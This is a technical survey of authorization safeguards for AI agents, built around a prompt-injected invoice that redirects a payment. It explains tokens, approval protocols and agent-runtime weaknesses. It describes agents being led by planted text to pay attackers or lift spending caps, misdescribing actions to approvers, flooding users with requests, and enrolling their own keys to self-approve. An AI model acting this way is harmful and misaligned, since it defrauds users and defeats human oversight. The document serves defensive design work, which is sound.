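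This chain's security depends on HMAC. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for macaroons, and Birgisson and colleagues credit López-Alt with complete proofs for three ways of building them. The proofs apply to an agent that has only the narrowed macaroon. But the runtime still has the original, which ends in sig1, and an agent that can read the runtime's files could use that instead.

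### Evidence from another service

A macaroon can also require fresh evidence from a third party. The runtime might add the restriction that the finance system confirms the invoice is still unpaid. This works as follows:

1. The runtime picks a new key and encrypts it, together with the condition, so that the finance system can read both.
2. It encrypts a second copy of the new key, using the macaroon's current last value. It adds both encrypted items to the macaroon as the next restriction.
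3. The agent's software sends the first item to the finance system. If the invoice is unpaid, the finance system uses the new key to create a second macaroon, which might last only a few seconds.
4. The agent's software ties the second macaroon to the first, for example by hashing their signatures together, and sends both to the gateway.
5. The gateway recomputes the chain, recovers the new key from the second encrypted copy and uses it to check the finance system's macaroon.

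If the agent mistakenly sends its request to a dishonest service, step 4 stops that service from reusing the finance system's confirmation for itself.

The gateway gets an answer that is only seconds old without needing a direct relationship with the finance system. The finance system still has to keep an accurate record of which invoices the company has paid.

### Limits of macaroons

Only a service with the root key can check an HMAC-based macaroon, and anyone with that key can rewrite its restrictions. *CAPMAS* (2026) points out that an agent in the middle of a delegation chain therefore can't verify the restrictions it reads, so other parties can mislead it about what it is passing on. Biscuit tokens avoid this by using public-key signatures. *Vouchsafe* (2026) notes that these signatures let a verifier check a token offline.

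A macaroon also permits everything that its restrictions do not exclude. If the runtime omits "payee is S", the agent may pay anyone up to the amount limit. Birgisson and colleagues describe a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Old macaroons may not restrict operations, because reading was the only one available, so they would permit deletion too. The service has to refuse deletion by default and allow it only through new macaroons. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which the macaroon format does not enforce.

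If a service stores each macaroon's root key in a database, it can cancel the macaroon by deleting that row. It can avoid keeping the database by encrypting the root key inside the macaroon's identifier, but then it needs another way to cancel, such as a short expiry time or a list of cancelled macaroons.

Developers still build on macaroons despite these limits. *AIP* reports that a 2026 Google DeepMind paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, proposes macaroon-based tokens for delegation between agents. *AIP* describes macaroons as suitable where one organization runs everything and trusts every service that checks them.

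### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

The invoice token is a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it. A thief would gain little from this one, which only allows payments to S of up to $120 within 30 seconds. A token that lasts a week and lets its holder pay anyone is much more dangerous, especially if it enters the model's context and leaks from there.

The standard by Fett and colleagues makes a stolen token useless by itself. The client, which for an agent would be its runtime, creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server issues a token tied to the public key. The client signs a new proof with its private key for every request. The proof covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The receiving service checks the proof with the public key, so a thief who has only the token cannot produce a valid proof.

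The client chooses the time that goes into the proof, so it can create proofs dated in the future. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who does this on a work computer, copies the proofs to another machine and uses them later, out of reach of the bank's audit controls. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent nonce, an unpredictable value that the server chooses. The client then can't prepare proofs far in advance. Although a nonce is traditionally a number used only once, this standard lets a client send the same one several times, so the server detects repeated proofs through their unique identifiers.

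*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a simpler exchange for agents. The verifier sends a random string. A security layer, which manages the agent's private keys, signs the string and sends it back.

Audience restrictions and key binding can both stop a dishonest service from taking a token it receives and using it somewhere else. Fett and colleagues report that audience restrictions have proved "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments". They consider key binding more robust, because the dishonest service lacks the private key.

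Key binding only partly protects the invoice payment, because the proof covers the web address but not the body of the request, where an account number would normally go. The same proof is therefore valid whether the body contains S or X. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the standard simple. They rely on encryption to stop outsiders from changing the body in transit, but encryption can't correct an account number that was wrong when the client sent it.

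Fett and colleagues also warn about an attacker who runs code inside the client. Even if that code can't copy the private key, it can have the client sign new proofs for as long as the client is online. An attacker who controls only the text of an invoice may get a similar result. If the model outputs a request to pay X and the runtime signs every request the model makes, the bank receives a request for the wrong payment with a valid proof from the client.

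### Binding a token to the action and the data behind it

A token can cover the payment itself instead of just its sender. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes a runtime that treats each action somewhat as an insurer treats a risk. The model never receives credentials for the database or payment system and can only propose actions, which go through three stages:

- **Quote.** The runtime converts the proposal into a standard form, such as "pay account S $120". It checks the relevant data and estimates how much money to hold in reserve in case the action causes a loss. Nothing outside the runtime changes yet.
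- **Bind.** If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the runtime deducts it and issues a token. It makes the deduction in one indivisible step, so two agents that share a budget cannot both spend the same money. If the reserve doesn't fit, the runtime substitutes a safer action, such as drafting the payment for a person to approve.
- **Commit.** The program that carries out the action checks that everything still matches what the runtime recorded at the quote stage. If anything differs, the runtime has to produce a new quote or fall back on the safer action.

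The token contains a hash of the action in its standard form and a hash of the data the runtime read for the quote. It also contains the policy version, the position in the budget ledger, the largest reserve allowed and an expiry time.

If the agent obtains a token for S and then tries to pay X, the action hash does not match. The data hash guards against relying on an outdated check. If the company removes S from the supplier list ten seconds after the runtime reads it, the simpler invoice token still passes unless someone cancels it, but under Chen's design the list's hash changes, so the runtime has to start again.

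Developers have to choose carefully which data the hash covers. If it covers the whole supplier list, adding an unrelated supplier voids the token for S. If it covers too little, the runtime misses changes that matter. Identical data also has to produce identical hashes, so Chen sorts tables into a fixed order, rounds decimals to six places and converts all times to one time zone.

The action hash protects the standard form of an action, so a mistake in converting the action to that form carries through to the token. In one of Chen's tests, an early version of the rules treated a destructive database command as an ordinary external request because it arrived through a general-purpose tool. The runtime set aside 230 units instead of 1,000, and the command ran. The corrected version checks the command itself before setting the reserve. Another test split a $500 refund into ten $50 coupons,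 each small enough to pass without a reserve. Each coupon's token could be accurate even though no one had approved the total, so the corrected rules add up related payments before allowing any of them.

Chen also had three models propose actions on a live database. In all 30 runs with a small budget, the runtime prevented the loss that occurred without it. But the budget was always too small for the harmful action, so these runs mainly tested the reserve calculation rather than the hashes.

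Tokens of this kind do not cover anything beyond the tool call. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested one that covers a command's exact arguments and found that it does not cover other programs the command starts.

### When the issuer signs whatever the model asks for

Suppose the agent reads the doctored invoice and requests a token from the approval service to pay X $120, and the service signs one. The HMAC and audience are correct, the token is new, and the call matches it exactly. The gateway pays X, and the approval service has become a confused deputy.

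None of the refinements helps. The proof of possession is valid because the agent's own runtime holds the private key. A hash of "pay X $120" matches a call to pay X $120. The model might have the runtime add "payee is X" to the $5,000 macaroon, which would narrow it, as the design requires. Chen acknowledges that the framework offers no defense if an injection can get tokens issued directly.

The issuer therefore needs a source for the payee other than the model. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *PACE* (2026), software derives permissions only from the user's authenticated request, so the model's output can't create or widen them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao let the model request tokens and state a purpose, such as paying a bill, but their system doesn't treat this as evidence that the payment is legitimate. It separately checks where the payee came from and refuses to issue a token if the only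 source is untrusted content.

The model does not need to see the token either. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* describes a design that puts a signed token in the model's instructions and tells the model that risky calls require it. The model can ignore that instruction, so the protection comes from a separate check that the runtime makes before each call. The runtime could instead keep the token, as it can with capabilities, and attach it when the model proposes a matching payment.

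## Proofs and tests of human approval

Suppose the user says only "pay this invoice" and the agent proposes paying $120 to account X, which is not on the supplier list. The runtime has nothing to check X against, so it has to ask a person. It then needs evidence that the person saw the amount and the account and agreed to the payment. A "yes" in the chat is weak evidence because the agent may be able to write it. A correct one-time code shows that somebody had the code, but not which payment they meant to approve.

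Two papers from October 2026 examine what would count as good evidence of human approval. *I-HITL*, by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, proves which arrangements of devices can provide that evidence. Kodathala and colleagues built an approval system, analyzed it with a proof tool and tested it with simulated approvers. Neither group tested whether real people read what they approve.

### What an approval has to prove

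*I-HITL* stands for inalienable human-in-the-loop, meaning human approval that an agent can't take over. The formal model has a human, a service that carries out actions, and a platform between them, such as the user's laptop, which the agent controls completely. During enrollment, the service obtains a verification key, vk. During approval, it obtains a proof for one particular message, such as "pay S $120". A function called Verify then accepts or rejects that proof. A good protocol has two properties:

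- Completeness: if every party follows the protocol, nobody interferes and the human approves a message, the service obtains a proof that Verify accepts for that message.
- Approval-binding: if Verify accepts a proof for a message, the human received a request for exactly that message and approved it. This has to hold whatever the agent does on the platform, including interfering with enrollment and running many approval sessions at once.

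In symbols, approval-binding requires that for every message m and proof π the agent can produce:

```
Verify(vk, m, π) = 1  implies  Approved(m) = 1
```

Either property is easy to achieve alone, but having both is difficult. A service can be complete by accepting every payment, or approval-binding by refusing every payment.

The definitions leave out the human's judgment. If the user is shown "pay X $120" and approves it without reading, the approval still counts. The definitions also leave out replay, so a developer has to add a nonce to the message to stop one approval from covering two identical payments.

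### Approval through the agent's own platform

No protocol can be both complete and approval-binding if the human can reach the service only through the platform. Suppose a complete protocol exists. It gives the human a procedure to follow, such as reading a request and typing a response. The agent runs a copy of that procedure in software, with the answer set to yes. It gives the copy every message meant for the human and passes the copy's replies to the service. The service receives what it would have received from a real approval, so it accepts, because the protocol is complete. But the human never saw a request, so the protocol is not approval-binding.

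This proof assumes that the human starts with no secret that the agent lacks. Even a password set before the agent took over the laptop would not help for long, because the user would have to type it on the laptop, and the agent could then use it to approve a payment to X.

An emailed code has the same weakness if the agent can read the inbox. Circle, which provides cryptocurrency wallets for agents, emails the user a one-time code to confirm any change to a wallet's spending limits. In the *I-HITL* experiments, text planted in the user's email led 7 of 10 models, in at least one of 50 runs each, to remove a spending cap that only the user should have been able to change. (PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) gave the count as nine of ten, citing a post by the researchers' institute, but the current version of the paper has seven.)

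The researchers told Circle about this in September 2026. Circle now warns users to enter the code themselves and never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email. The protection still depends on every user following this advice. An agent that gets into the inbox some other way, such as through a browser that is already logged in, can still lift the cap.

### What a trusted device has to do

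A protocol with both properties becomes possible once the human has a device that the agent doesn't control. But the device also needs suitable connections to the human and to the service. *I-HITL* proves that a complete, approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The human can send the device messages that the agent can't forge, or the device can show the human messages that the agent can't read.
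- The device can send the service messages that the agent can't forge, or the service can send the device messages that the agent can't read.

The agent can pose as the human if the connection to the human is insecure, or as the device if the connection to the service is insecure.

If the device has buttons that software on the laptop can't press and a screen that the agent can't alter, it can display "pay S $120" and sign that message for the service when the user presses a button. A device with a private screen but no trustworthy buttons can use a code instead. It displays "pay S $120" with a fresh code, and the user types both into the laptop. The agent then sees the code but can't use it for a payment to X, because the device recorded the code with the payment to S and signs only if the payment and code match.

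The service also has to check that the key belongs to the device. Otherwise the agent could enroll its own key, and the service would accept every signature made with it. Some devices prove a key's origin with attestation, a certificate from the manufacturer showing that the device created the key.

Many familiar devices don't meet these conditions. A typical USB security key keeps its private key in secure hardware, supports attestation and requires a touch. But it has no screen, so the user has to read the payment on the laptop. The agent can display a payment to S while the security key signs a payment to X.

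| Device | Protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed or texted code | None | The agent may read the code, and nothing ties it to a payment |
| Authenticator app that generates codes | None | The code is the same whatever the payment |
| Security key without a screen | None | The laptop chooses what the user sees |
| Typical push-approval app | None | The service can't confirm that a genuine device holds the key |
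| Bank's handheld card reader | Weak | An honest user is safe, but a user can share the card and PIN with the agent |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Strong | It has its own screen and buttons, and a key that cannot leave the device |

Weak protection assumes that the user wants to keep control. Strong protection also stops a user from handing approval over to the agent, for example by leaving a bank card in a reader connected to the laptop. This matters to a service that must show regulators that a human approved each action. The user can still approve a bad payment, but can't credibly blame the agent for the approval.

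### Countersign

*I-HITL* presents Countersign, which was built to provide strong protection on devices people can already buy. It runs on Android phones, iPhones and Ledger hardware wallets, which are devices that protect cryptocurrency keys.

On Android, the phone's secure hardware creates a signing key that can't leave it and requires a fingerprint or similar check for each use. Certificates from Google let the service confirm these protections. For every approval, the service also gets fresh evidence that the phone has an unmodified operating system and the genuine Countersign app. The app displays the payment and blocks other apps from drawing over it. The secure hardware then signs after the user provides a fingerprint.

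The secure hardware detects the fingerprint but not what is on the screen, so the link between them depends on the phone's operating system. The operating system is far too large for people to analyze completely, as Anderson requires of the checking component. Countersign's own code is far smaller, with about 1,000 lines on the service and 150 in each app.

Android used to offer a better method, in which a secure component drew the prompt and signed a hash of what it displayed. Few developers adopted it, and Google deprecated it. On an iPhone, the service has only limited evidence that nobody has tampered with the operating system. A Ledger avoids most of this problem because its secure chip runs the app and controls what the user sees, but users have to buy and carry a separate device.

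A user who loses the device can't recover the key and has to enroll again. The researchers chose this because a user could give a backup of the key to the agent.

### Seven properties of an approval

Kodathala and colleagues compare human approval to two-factor login, where a code from a phone adds protection because a thief who steals the password doesn't automatically get the phone. They argue that an approval protects an action in the same way only if controlling the agent isn't enough to produce the approval, and if the approval covers exactly the action that runs. They break these two requirements down into seven properties.

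| Property | Requirement | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent can't read, forge, answer, cover up or replay an approval | The agent answers its own question |
| Effect binding | The approval covers every argument of the action that runs | The user approves S and the agent pays X |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and works once | S receives $240 |
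| Trusted rendering | Trusted code draws the request from the action itself, and different actions look different | The request describes S but the call contains X |
| Non-repudiation | An outsider can verify what the user's device signed | Nobody can settle a later dispute |
| Scope integrity | A standing permission stays within the limits the user approved | Permission for "similar payments" to S extends to X |
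| Flood resistance | The system limits requests and locks out an agent after repeated refusals | The user gives in on the twentieth request |

Trusted rendering allows one exception. The request can include the agent's own explanation, provided that it appears in a box labeled as untrusted.

The list is broader than approval-binding, which covers neither standing permissions nor floods of requests. Those omissions are serious for an agent that makes hundreds of calls a day, because the user will want to stop approving routine payments one at a time and is more likely to make a mistake if the requests keep coming.

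### Agent Step-Up

Agent Step-Up, the system that Kodathala and colleagues built to satisfy these properties, uses a gateway on a separate machine from the agent. The agent can submit calls to the gateway, but the gateway holds the credentials and runs the calls. A payment to S goes through it as follows:

1. The gateway converts the tool call into a canonical description, Δ, which has the same form however the agent wrote the call. It includes the tool, the arguments and their types, every recipient, the user and an expiry time. The agent's explanation is not part of it. If the call contains an argument that the tool's definition doesn't list, the gateway refuses it.
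2. The gateway computes a digest, h, which is a hash of the description. If its policy requires approval, it stores the description and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request.
3. Trusted code on the gateway draws a card from the description, and the user opens it on their phone. The title lists every recipient. The card marks invisible characters and keeps argument names that the agent chose apart from the trusted labels.
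4. The user approves with a passkey, a private key that the phone normally uses for signing in to websites. The phone signs a challenge that contains the digest.
5. The agent comes back with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent sends new arguments that don't match the digest, the gateway refuses and nothing runs.

The two hashes are:

```
h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))
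challenge = SHA-256(JCS({tag, h, approval identifier, nonce, g}))
```

JCS is a standard way of writing structured data so that the same data always produces the same bytes. This standard form also keeps an attacker from finding two different approvals that produce the same challenge. The tag is a fixed label, and g is the digest of any standing permission the user grants at the same time, or empty if there is none.

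The fifth step matters most for the invoice. The gateway already has the call it will run, so the agent can't replace S with X after the user approves. Many systems instead check the approval and then run the call with whatever arguments the agent supplies.

The user can also tick "allow similar" on the card. The gateway then creates a standing permission that fixes the recipient, account and most other arguments. Only an amount, up to a limit, and some free text can vary. The permission applies to one tool in one session, and it has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.

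Kodathala and colleagues say that other designs already had most of these parts, and they list one from Microsoft among the closest. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit (Microsoft, 2026) enforces policies on agents while they run. Its approval design, from June 2026, hashes the complete action, allows each approval to be used only once, and blocks the action if a check fails. A language model's output does not count as human approval under this design.

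This was the strongest outside design that Kodathala and colleagues tested. When they changed an action after approval, its digest no longer matched and the toolkit refused to run it. But the design doesn't include the approver's own signature over the action. It also relies on the surrounding application to limit requests, and the testers were able to open 50 pending requests.

### What the Tamarin proofs establish

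Tamarin is a program that takes a model of a security protocol and a statement about it, called a lemma, and tries to prove the lemma for any number of sessions or find an attack that violates it. In the model of Agent Step-Up, the agent chooses every call, sees every signature and everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message, but it can't forge signatures or reverse hashes.

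Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin to check 53 lemmas and got the verdict they expected on all of them. For some of the lemmas, they expected Tamarin to find an attack, because those lemmas were about weaker designs or about Agent Step-Up without one of its assumptions. Tamarin therefore proved fewer than 53 security guarantees.

The proofs use three assumptions:

- Honest reading: the user decides from the trusted parts of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
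- Closed enrollment: only the person who holds the phone can register the user's first passkey.
- Honest display: the page on the phone shows the card for the same action that the passkey signs.

| Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| One approval leads to at most one execution | None of the three |
| If a payment runs, the user's device signed the digest of that payment | Closed enrollment |
| If an outsider accepts a record of approval, the user's device signed exactly that record | Closed enrollment |
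| If a payment runs, the user approved that payment beforehand | All three |
| A payment under a standing permission stays within the approved tool, recipient and amount | All three |

Tamarin found attacks when the researchers removed any one of the assumptions. Without closed enrollment, the agent can register its own passkey for a user who has none and approve its own calls. Without honest display, the phone can show a payment to S while the passkey signs a payment to X. A passkey signs a challenge without displaying what the challenge stands for, so the user has to rely on the page to show it.

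Without honest reading, the agent can write an explanation that describes a small payment to a friend while the call sends a large one to an attacker. The user believes the explanation and approves. The guarantees about the signature still hold, because the device did sign the digest of the harmful payment. An outsider could verify that signature and still not know whether the user understood what they were approving.

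The same lemmas show how other designs fail. A "yes" in the chat fails both agent independence and effect binding, as does a one-time code passed through the agent. If the agent writes the card's text, the signature covers the right call, but the user may have read a description of a different one. Replacing the passkey with a shared-key authentication code loses only non-repudiation, since the gateway could have produced the code itself.

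The model leaves out the free text that a standing permission allows, so the proofs place no limit on what the agent writes there. It also assumes that two different actions never produce the same card, which the researchers tested in the code but did not prove. Honest reading is another assumption, and Tamarin can't check it because it concerns human behavior.

Agent Step-Up assumes that an attacker can't compromise the phone. In Countersign, the phone supplies evidence about its app and operating system, so the service can check part of that assumption.

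### Approval in ten agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues also examined how ten agent runtimes and software libraries handle approval. They ran nine of them with a simple program in place of the model, and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They did not test proprietary coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor.

They could measure effect binding in eight approval mechanisms:

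- Three passed: OpenAI's Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval for running code, and the Python library for MCP.
- Google's ADK passed in part. It rejected mismatched approvals that came through its normal interface, but a program able to write to its session database could change the arguments.
- Four failed: LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and a CrewAI mechanism that checks calls before they run.

LangGraph and Agno fail because, when a task resumes, they take the arguments from its saved state, even if those arguments have changed since the user approved them. Pydantic AI takes them from a message history that the caller supplies. In CrewAI, later code can alter arguments that earlier code approved, which the researchers rate as a minor gap.

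Five mechanisms used each approval only once under normal conditions but would reuse it if someone restored an earlier saved state. The record of use was part of the state, so restoring an earlier version erased that record.

The researchers could measure flooding in seven mechanisms, and none of them limited the number of approval requests. In five, a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals. From reading the interfaces, the researchers also concluded that no runtime produces a signed approval record that an outsider could verify. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual draft and not a standard, proposes such a record for a single approved action.

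Effect binding doesn't guarantee an accurate display. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question through a form. The library kept the payment details on the server, where the agent couldn't change them, but it passed the server's wording to the user unaltered. In one test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical requests. MCP's specification already tells developers to use another method for sensitive interactions.

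These findings cover what each runtime provides by default. Developers can add a careful display, store approvals separately and let only a trusted service resume a task, but those who only turn on the approval feature may get much less protection than they would expect from its name.

### Tests with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested Agent Step-Up without human participants, using simple programs and language models as approvers. One program compares the whole card with the user's task and never makes a mistake. Another checks only the main fields and misses differences at rates the researchers assumed, such as 20% for a small change in an email address. A third accepts any explanation the agent gives, and a fourth approves 30% of requests without checking them.

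The researchers ran 27,108 scripted trials with a hostile agent. They also used 609 pairings of a user task with an attack from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for testing prompt injection.

Binding reliably stopped changes and reuse after approval. With the program that reads only the main fields, attacks that changed the action after approval, reused the approval or stretched a standing permission succeeded every time when an approval covered a whole run or session, but none succeeded against Agent Step-Up. The protection against changed actions and reused approvals doesn't depend on how attentive the approver is, because the gateway runs only the stored call, and only once. Attention does matter for standing permissions, because a careless approval also approves later uses. With the program that sometimes approves without reading, 70% of attempts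 to stretch a permission to a new recipient succeeded.

The trusted card matters when the agent misdescribes what it is about to do. In the AgentDojo tests, false descriptions succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% with Agent Step-Up. That 3% consisted of actions that the policy allowed without approval. These figures are for the program that never makes a mistake. With the program that accepts the agent's explanation, the rate was 54% for both designs, because Agent Step-Up also displays that explanation. Removing the explanation reduced Agent Step-Up's rate to 5%.

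Real users probably fall somewhere between those two programs, but nobody has measured where. It therefore seems sensible to leave out the agent's explanation of why an action is a good idea, at least for payments, because a user can judge "pay X $120" without it.

A card also has to show the whole action. In tests with honest descriptions, the program that reads only the main fields let through 6% of attacks with the full card and 20% with a card showing only the payee and amount. The shorter card suits payments but omits an email's text and extra recipients.

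### The second device

Agent Step-Up sends the card to the user's phone. The researchers compared this with showing the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a signature. The results matched in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in all AgentDojo tests. The three differences arose because only the phone version offered standing permissions, so the second device itself made no measurable difference.

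This doesn't contradict the proof that a trusted device is necessary, because the tests and the proof assume different attackers. In the *I-HITL* proof, the agent fully controls the computer, including what appears on the screen, but in the tests it could not tamper with the screen, which therefore already served as a trusted device. A trusted prompt on the same computer may be enough for a company whose agent can only read invoices and request payments. The phone is worth the trouble if the agent can run arbitrary code on that computer, or if the company needs a signature to show someone else later.

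### Language models as approvers

Some agent products already send approval requests to another language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine vendors 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled attacks. When the models had only the agent's description, they refused 30% of the harmful requests. With the trusted card, they refused 98%, and every model improved.

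One harmful request was an email with a hidden extra recipient. The agent's description left out that recipient, and all 15 models approved the request. When the card listed both addresses, all 15 refused it. The models couldn't have found the extra recipient by reasoning more carefully about the description, so much of the improvement came from giving them the relevant facts.

The models did worst on the card, at 88%, when an attack replaced a value with a plausible alternative, such as an account number with two digits swapped. This resembles the invoice problem, where an approver with no independent record of the supplier's account number may have little reason to doubt X.

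The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the card, but none when shown the agent's descriptions. Most of these refusals were due to the test materials, which used placeholder text for the contents of emails and files. The models objected to this text in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

These are good results for a reviewer with no other safeguard, but the test was small and the attackers did not adapt their requests to each model. The results also do not show how well people would do with the same cards.

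### Approval flooding

A hostile agent can keep submitting bad requests until the user approves one. Agent Step-Up limits this flooding by allowing one pending request per session and three per user, and by locking out an agent after three refusals. In tests with the program that reads only the main fields, flooding succeeded every time without these limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them.

Limits only partly reduce the risk, because a bad request may be accepted within a few attempts. If an approver wrongly accepts each bad request with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 20%, at least one of three attempts succeeds about 49% of the time. Binding each approval to an exact action doesn't change this, because the user did approve the action that runs.

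Asking less often might keep users more attentive, but it also lets more actions through unchecked. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each request made the user more likely to approve the next one. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything and 62% when it never asked. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, but 25 of those percentage points came from actions the system no longer asked about. The best policy depended on how quickly the researchers assumed users tire, so a company can't choose one from these results without studying its own users.

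## Where published specifications keep credentials and policies

Besides approvals, the authorization state includes the bank key, the supplier list and the daily budget, which also need a safe place. Several organizations have published protocols and architectures that specify where to keep them. These documents are good evidence of what designers intend but weak evidence that a design works. For example, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a detailed architecture for agents that manage servers, but acknowledges that it reports no measurements of attacks, delays or costs.

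### Credential brokers

Many of these designs include a credential broker, a service that holds a secret and uses it on the agent's behalf. In Podala Narasimha's version, a gateway checks the calls and separate tool servers hold the credentials. A payment of $120 to supplier S would go through it like this:

1. The model proposes the payment. The runtime sends the gateway the tool's name and arguments, but no bank key.
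2. The gateway confirms which agent is calling and which user it is working for.
3. The gateway passes the agent, user, tool and arguments to a policy engine, a program that applies written rules and returns a decision.
4. If the rules allow the payment, the gateway forwards the call to the payment tool's server. This server gets the bank key from a secret store, adds it to the request and contacts the bank.
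5. The server returns the bank's answer without the key, and the runtime adds the answer to the model's context.

The key never enters the context, so an injected instruction can't make the agent reveal it. For this to work, the agent must also have no other route to the bank. Podala Narasimha's network rules let the agent contact only the gateway, the model and the DNS service.

*AAP* (2026), an Internet-Draft, not a standard, makes it a basic requirement to keep credentials out of the model's context, because an attacker might induce an agent to disclose a secret or misuse it. A broker reliably prevents only the disclosure. If the policy allows any payment up to $500 and an attacker induces the agent to send $120 to account X, the broker will add the bank key to the payment, and the attacker will get the money without needing the key.

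Podala Narasimha lists harmful actions that the policy permits among the risks that remain, and relies on human reviewers to catch them.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) launched in November 2024 with no authorization rules. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) describes how each of the four later revisions changed the rules. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026, and the next is planned for 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026).

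The rules use three roles from OAuth. The client is the agent's side of the connection, the MCP server provides the tools, and the authorization server issues access tokens, asking the user for consent if necessary. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the authorization server determines who is asking and what permissions they have. The MCP server then checks whether the token is valid for that server and whether its own policy allows the call.

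**Token audience.** Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens meant for it. A client requesting a token must name the server where it will use the token, even if the authorization server ignores the name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the name ties a token to its audience only if the authorization server supports this.

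The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids token passthrough, which means that an MCP server calling another service, such as a bank, must not forward the client's token. It has to use a separate token from the bank's own authorization server. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding could let clients bypass the MCP server's limits and cause the bank's logs to show the wrong party. The bank might also assume that the MCP server had validated a token when it hadn't. The ban makes the MCP server a kind of credential broker, because it holds the bank's token and the client never needs it.

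The MCP specification describes a confused deputy problem that can arise when an MCP server connects many clients to an outside service under a single ID. If the user has already consented for one client, the service may recognize the ID and skip the consent screen when a malicious client connects. The MCP server must therefore get the user's consent for each client separately before it contacts the service. Its consent page must name the client, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the tokens.

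These rules don't protect the invoice payment, because a request to pay X can come with a valid token for the right server. The specification lets each server decide whether to require broader permissions for some arguments than for others.

Permissions can also grow as the agent works. When a token doesn't cover a call, the server should reply with the permissions the call needs. A client acting for a user should then request a new token with those permissions plus the ones it requested earlier. This saves the user from repeated consent screens, but it is the opposite of attenuation. A long session can end with a much more powerful token than any single step required.

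Authorization in MCP is still optional, although SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported a month before the new revision's release that it would mandate OAuth 2.1. The released text requires OAuth 2.1 of authorization servers, but an MCP server may operate without authorization. The rules also cover only servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's machine and exchanges messages directly with the client should instead take its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings it receives from the operating system. An agent with a shell on that machine may be able to read those credentials.

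The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to remember something between requests now gives the client a handle, such as a workflow number, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. The handle can pass through the model's context and leak from there, so *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity and recommends tying each handle to the user identified by the verified token. SC Media cites a warning from Akamai, a security and cloud company, that attackers could otherwise hijack workflows by manipulating state that the client holds.

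Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits. That figure doesn't show how many servers follow the current rules, and Dhamsania expects servers from the protocol's first year to rely on outdated assumptions.

### A paused task in Agent2Agent

MCP connects agents to tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give a task to another, possibly at a different company. Suppose a bookkeeping agent asks a payment agent to pay an invoice. If the payment agent lacks permission, it can pause the task in a state called "authorization required". The bookkeeping agent can then pause its own task in the same way, and the request can pass up the chain until it reaches a person.

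AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes the specification's working draft, under which agents must not treat the change to a paused state, "by itself, as authorization for any particular operation". They also can't assume that a credential they receive during the pause covers later messages in the same task.

The A2A draft leaves the meaning of the user's answer to the agent's developers, the credential's issuer or a protocol extension. If the user says yes, A2A doesn't define whether that covers one payment to X or every payment to X this month, when the permission expires, or how to revoke it. Two compliant agents could therefore treat the same answer differently. If one accepts it for any later payment, a single yes could be replayed or smuggled into another request.

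A2A messages also have no standard field for the requested operation, so the receiving agent has to infer it from free text. A gateway between the two agents therefore cannot reliably find the payee and compare it with the supplier list. AGNTCY, a project that develops identity tools for agents, suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation it wants. The declaration would only be allowed to narrow the caller's permissions, because otherwise a caller could authorize itself. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension.

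AGNTCY's tools can hold a call until a person approves it on a registered device. The approval notification shows the calling agent, the agent or service it is calling, and the tool. The user would also need to see the call's arguments to tell a payment to S from a payment to X.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

For purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives the user's answer a definite form. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what the user authorized. The first version, from September 2025, has three kinds:

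- A **cart mandate** is for a user who is present. The merchant signs a list of the items and the price, and the user reviews the list and signs it too.
- An **intent mandate** is for a user who wants the agent to buy something later. The user signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline.
- A **payment mandate** informs the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

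A separate provider, such as a digital wallet, keeps the card details so that the shopping agent doesn't have to handle them.

If an injected instruction changes the cart after the user signs it, the signature no longer matches. An intent mandate protects less because the agent chooses the purchase after the user has left, so a dishonest shop that meets all the mandate's conditions can still get the order. As with any approval, the user also needs a display they can trust.

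### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

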